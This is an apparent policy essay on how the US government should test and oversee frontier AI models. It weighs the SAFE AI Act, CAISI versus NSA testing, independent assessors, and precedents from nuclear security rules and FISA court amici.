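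In Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), the sponsors promised incident reports and more transparency from AI companies but did not mention publishing the regulator's own decisions. Company disclosures would help the public judge developers, but much of the secrecy in 2026 came from the government. A separate bill, the AI Incident Reporting Act, comes closer to addressing that secrecy. De Mooy writes that it would require the Commerce Department to tell congressional leaders and the relevant committees when a company reports a serious incident. The Office of Rep. Whitesides describes another bill, which would have CAISI track how well AI systems can develop their successors.

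**Appeals.** The sponsors of the SAFE AI Act also promised due process. By default, a company could sue under the Administrative Procedure Act over a refused licence or an order to halt a release, which it can't do under export control law. That is a large improvement for developers, but a model may be outdated before a lawsuit ends, so a quick appeal inside government would still be useful. People who think the regulator approved a dangerous model would find it much harder to get into court.

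Under the SAFE AI Act, the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately, but most other provisions would wait 18 months. In the meantime, a secretary could stop a model before the standards for judging it existed, much as Lutnick did in June, though with clearer authority from Congress. Emergency orders could expire after 30 days unless the secretary published reasons and a judge agreed to an extension. A new regulator wouldn't stop BIS from sending is-informed letters unless Congress also amended the export control law.

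State law matters because state officials can demand and publish information that the federal government withholds. In *Congress Should Do Something* (2026), Bullock, a lawyer at LawAI, called the Great American AI Act the best federal framework yet proposed, but thought its sweeping restrictions on state law would make it do more harm than good. Supporters of a single federal standard have a fair point about cost, since a developer may otherwise face dozens of different rules. Representative Scott Peters backed the July FRONTIER Act partly to avoid what he called a "fifty-state patchwork".

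None of these bills is close to becoming law. Eleven AI bills cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, after which sponsors must reintroduce unfinished bills. Companies are also offering their own versions. Anthropic circulated a draft to lawmakers, which leaked in October. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, argued that the draft was much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and might make dangerous releases harder to stop than they are now.

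### Should CAISI or the NSA do the testing?

OpenAI proposed in June 2026 that advanced models should pass a check tied to CAISI before release. The main argument for CAISI is that outsiders can oversee it. GAO has firmer rights to its records than to the NSA's, ordinary congressional committees can question its staff in public, and outside scientists can read and criticise its methods when its superiors let it publish them.

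The obvious difficulty is CAISI's size. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) observes that OpenAI's check would bind only to the extent that CAISI could keep up with new releases. OpenAI's blueprint also relies on private assessors, who would have to build their business from scratch. The institute suggests that government testers might be faster and more independent, since there are only about five leading developers. As a backstop, the blueprint would hold companies liable for severe harms, but it states this as a single principle and leaves lawmakers to write a workable standard.

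The NSA already has the secure buildings and the hackers. It also knows things about foreign attackers that it can't share with most civilian scientists. A tester without that knowledge might dismiss a model's trick as a curiosity even though a hostile intelligence service was already using it. In August the NSA's deputy director said the agency wanted access to "all" AI models (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*). Moving the work elsewhere would probably delay it by months while models improve quickly.

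But the NSA's expertise in testing doesn't mean its director should also make the final decision. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, with no outside expert to catch a mistake. The federation proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory and part of the nonprofit MITRE, assess models. These centres have the facilities and staff to do so, and don't take money from the developers. Agencies would still make the final decision, and NIST would publish criteria for trusted partners.

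This would slow reviews, as the federation admits. It would also give less independence than it seems to, because the centres depend on the agencies that sponsor them. One centre on the federation's list, a computing centre at the Institute for Defense Analyses, works mainly for the NSA. Such a centre might well catch a bad calculation, but it would be in a weaker position to tell its main customer that the whole threshold was wrong.

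Private assessors have a reason to go easy on developers who choose and pay them. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a body to accredit and fund evaluators so that developers don't have to pay them. The Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, warns in *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) that badly designed outside assessment could protect AI companies more than people. For instance, a company that passes a narrow test could cite it in court after a harm the test didn't cover.

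Another plan would have civilian and security agencies write the standard together. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) proposes a common hazard scale, modelled on nuclear facility categories and laboratory biosafety levels. NIST, the Energy Department's laboratories, and the defence, intelligence and health agencies would set the levels, test them against real incidents and publish them within six months. Outsiders could then debate which safeguards each level needs without seeing the test tasks. But with so many agencies involved, a committee might struggle to find out who had insisted on a particular level.

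Some legislators want stronger testing but have not settled who should run it. In October Senators Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, and Mike Rounds, a Republican, asked the administration for federal safety standards and independent testing (Johnson 2026, *Senators press Trump admin to rally federal government around AI safety, security*). They wrote to Jay Clayton, who leads the Super Intelligence Force, and Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell, Rounds Urge White House to Build Strong, Coordinated Approach*.

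The best arrangement is probably for the NSA to run the classified hacking tests and for a civilian official to decide, under published criteria, what to do about the results. That official would need a legal duty to publish. The Great American AI Act would leave the choice of CAISI's director to the Commerce Secretary, who signed the Anthropic letter.

### Public rules and secret details at nuclear power stations

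The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American nuclear power stations, has used a similar split between public rules and secret details for decades. Each station must be able to defend against a defined kind of attack, called the design basis threat. After the attacks of September 2001, the NRC tightened this requirement through orders issued without public comment. In 2005 Congress told it to write a rule instead. The NRC published a draft that November and the final rule in March 2007.

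The rule describes the attackers in general terms. They are well trained and may work in several teams or have help from an insider. They may use automatic weapons, vehicle bombs, boats and cyber-attacks. The NRC keeps details that would help someone plan a raid, such as how many attackers the guards must be able to stop, in separate documents. It shows these only to people who have passed a background check and need the information for their work.

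People could therefore argue about the main question without seeing the secret numbers. Many commenters wanted stations to defend themselves against attacks from the air. The NRC refused, mainly because it considered this a job for the military and other agencies. The consumer group Public Citizen and others sued, so the NRC had to defend its reasons in court. A federal appeals court upheld the rule in 2009. That same year, the NRC separately required designers of new reactors to assess what would happen if a large aircraft hit the reactor.

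The secret half of the process worked less well. GAO, whose auditors could read the protected documents, reported in 2006 that NRC staff had dropped some weapons from the proposed threat after hearing from the industry. GAO found that this made it look as if the staff had considered what companies thought they could reasonably defend against, instead of what terrorists might do. Unlike the public, the companies had clearance to comment on the details. AI developers would have the same advantage in any closed discussion of a hacking threshold, so the design needs an auditor with access to the protected information.

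The NRC also stages mock attacks on each station, normally every three years, and the law requires it to report on them to Congress every year in public and classified versions. The NSA could report on its model reviews in the same way. Some parts of the precedent won't transfer as easily. AI models change faster than power stations, and the NRC took nearly four years to replace the 2003 orders with the final rule. The NRC is also less independent than it was, because Trump dismissed one of its commissioners in June 2025.

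### Outside lawyers in a secret court

The other precedent brings an outsider into the secret discussion. For most of its history, the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court heard only from the government. The 2015 law that ended the bulk collection of phone records also required the court to keep a list of at least five outsiders who are eligible for security clearances. When a case raises a new or significant legal question, the court must appoint one of them to present arguments on it, unless a judge decides that this isn't appropriate. Most people on the list are lawyers, but the law also allows technical experts.

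Outside lawyers appointed to advise the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court have had some success. In 2015 Amy Jeffress, a former Justice Department official, challenged the way the FBI searched Section 702 data for information about Americans. The judge rejected most of her argument but ordered the FBI to report certain searches to the court. In 2018, after hearing from outside lawyers, another judge found that the FBI's search procedures broke the law, in part because the bureau didn't keep proper records of which searches concerned Americans. A higher court agreed about the records in 2019, and the FBI had to change its procedures. The public could later read much of this in redacted opinions.

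The arrangement depends heavily on judges noticing that they need help. In 2016 and 2017 the court approved four applications to wiretap Carter Page, a former adviser to Trump's campaign, without appointing an outside lawyer. The Justice Department's inspector general later found 17 significant errors or omissions in them. The applications raised no obvious new question of law, and an outsider might have missed the errors anyway because they were factual. The 2015 law also gave the outsiders no right to appeal, and a 2024 law limited them to the issues the judge identifies.

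For AI, the factual problem would be the bigger one, because a dispute over a hacking threshold is mostly about evidence. A cleared advocate in a model review would need engineers as well as lawyers, and the right to see the raw results. But the role would fill a gap, because nobody in these reviews currently has the job of arguing that a threshold is too lax.

### How the reforms do on the five tests

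The ratings in the table reflect what each reform would add to current American arrangements. "Partly" means the improvement depends on how officials or Congress write the details.

| Reform | Authority | Reasons | Prior objection | Evidence | Reversal | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publish criteria, time limits and yearly totals | Partly | Yes | No | No | No | Totals may identify a company |
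| Public screen, open to comment, beside secret tests | No | Partly | Yes | No | No | Developers may aim just below it |
| Commerce regulator created by statute | Yes | Yes | Yes, unless Congress exempts it | Partly | Yes, in court | Slow to start |
| Federally funded research centres as assessors | No | No | No | Partly | No | Longer reviews |
| Cleared advocate in each review | No | No | Partly | Yes | Partly | Few qualified people without ties to developers |
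| Emergency orders and private letters that expire | Partly | Yes | No | No | Yes | A dangerous model could return too soon |

A statute is the best of these reforms because only a statute gives outsiders rights they can enforce in court. The president could order the first reform immediately, and the NSA would lose very little, but he could also cancel it as easily as his administration told CAISI to stop publishing. In an emergency, none of the reforms would give people outside the government and the company much chance to object before a restriction took effect. They could object soon afterwards if the restriction had an end date and officials had to justify extending it.

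Access to evidence is the hardest to improve by changing the rules alone. Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) makes the point in its title that an evaluator who can enter the building may still learn nothing useful. An auditor or advocate would need to rerun some of the NSA's tests and try different settings, such as allowing ten attempts at each task instead of one. That takes computing power, time with the model and people who could earn far more at an AI company, so Congress would have to pay for it every year.
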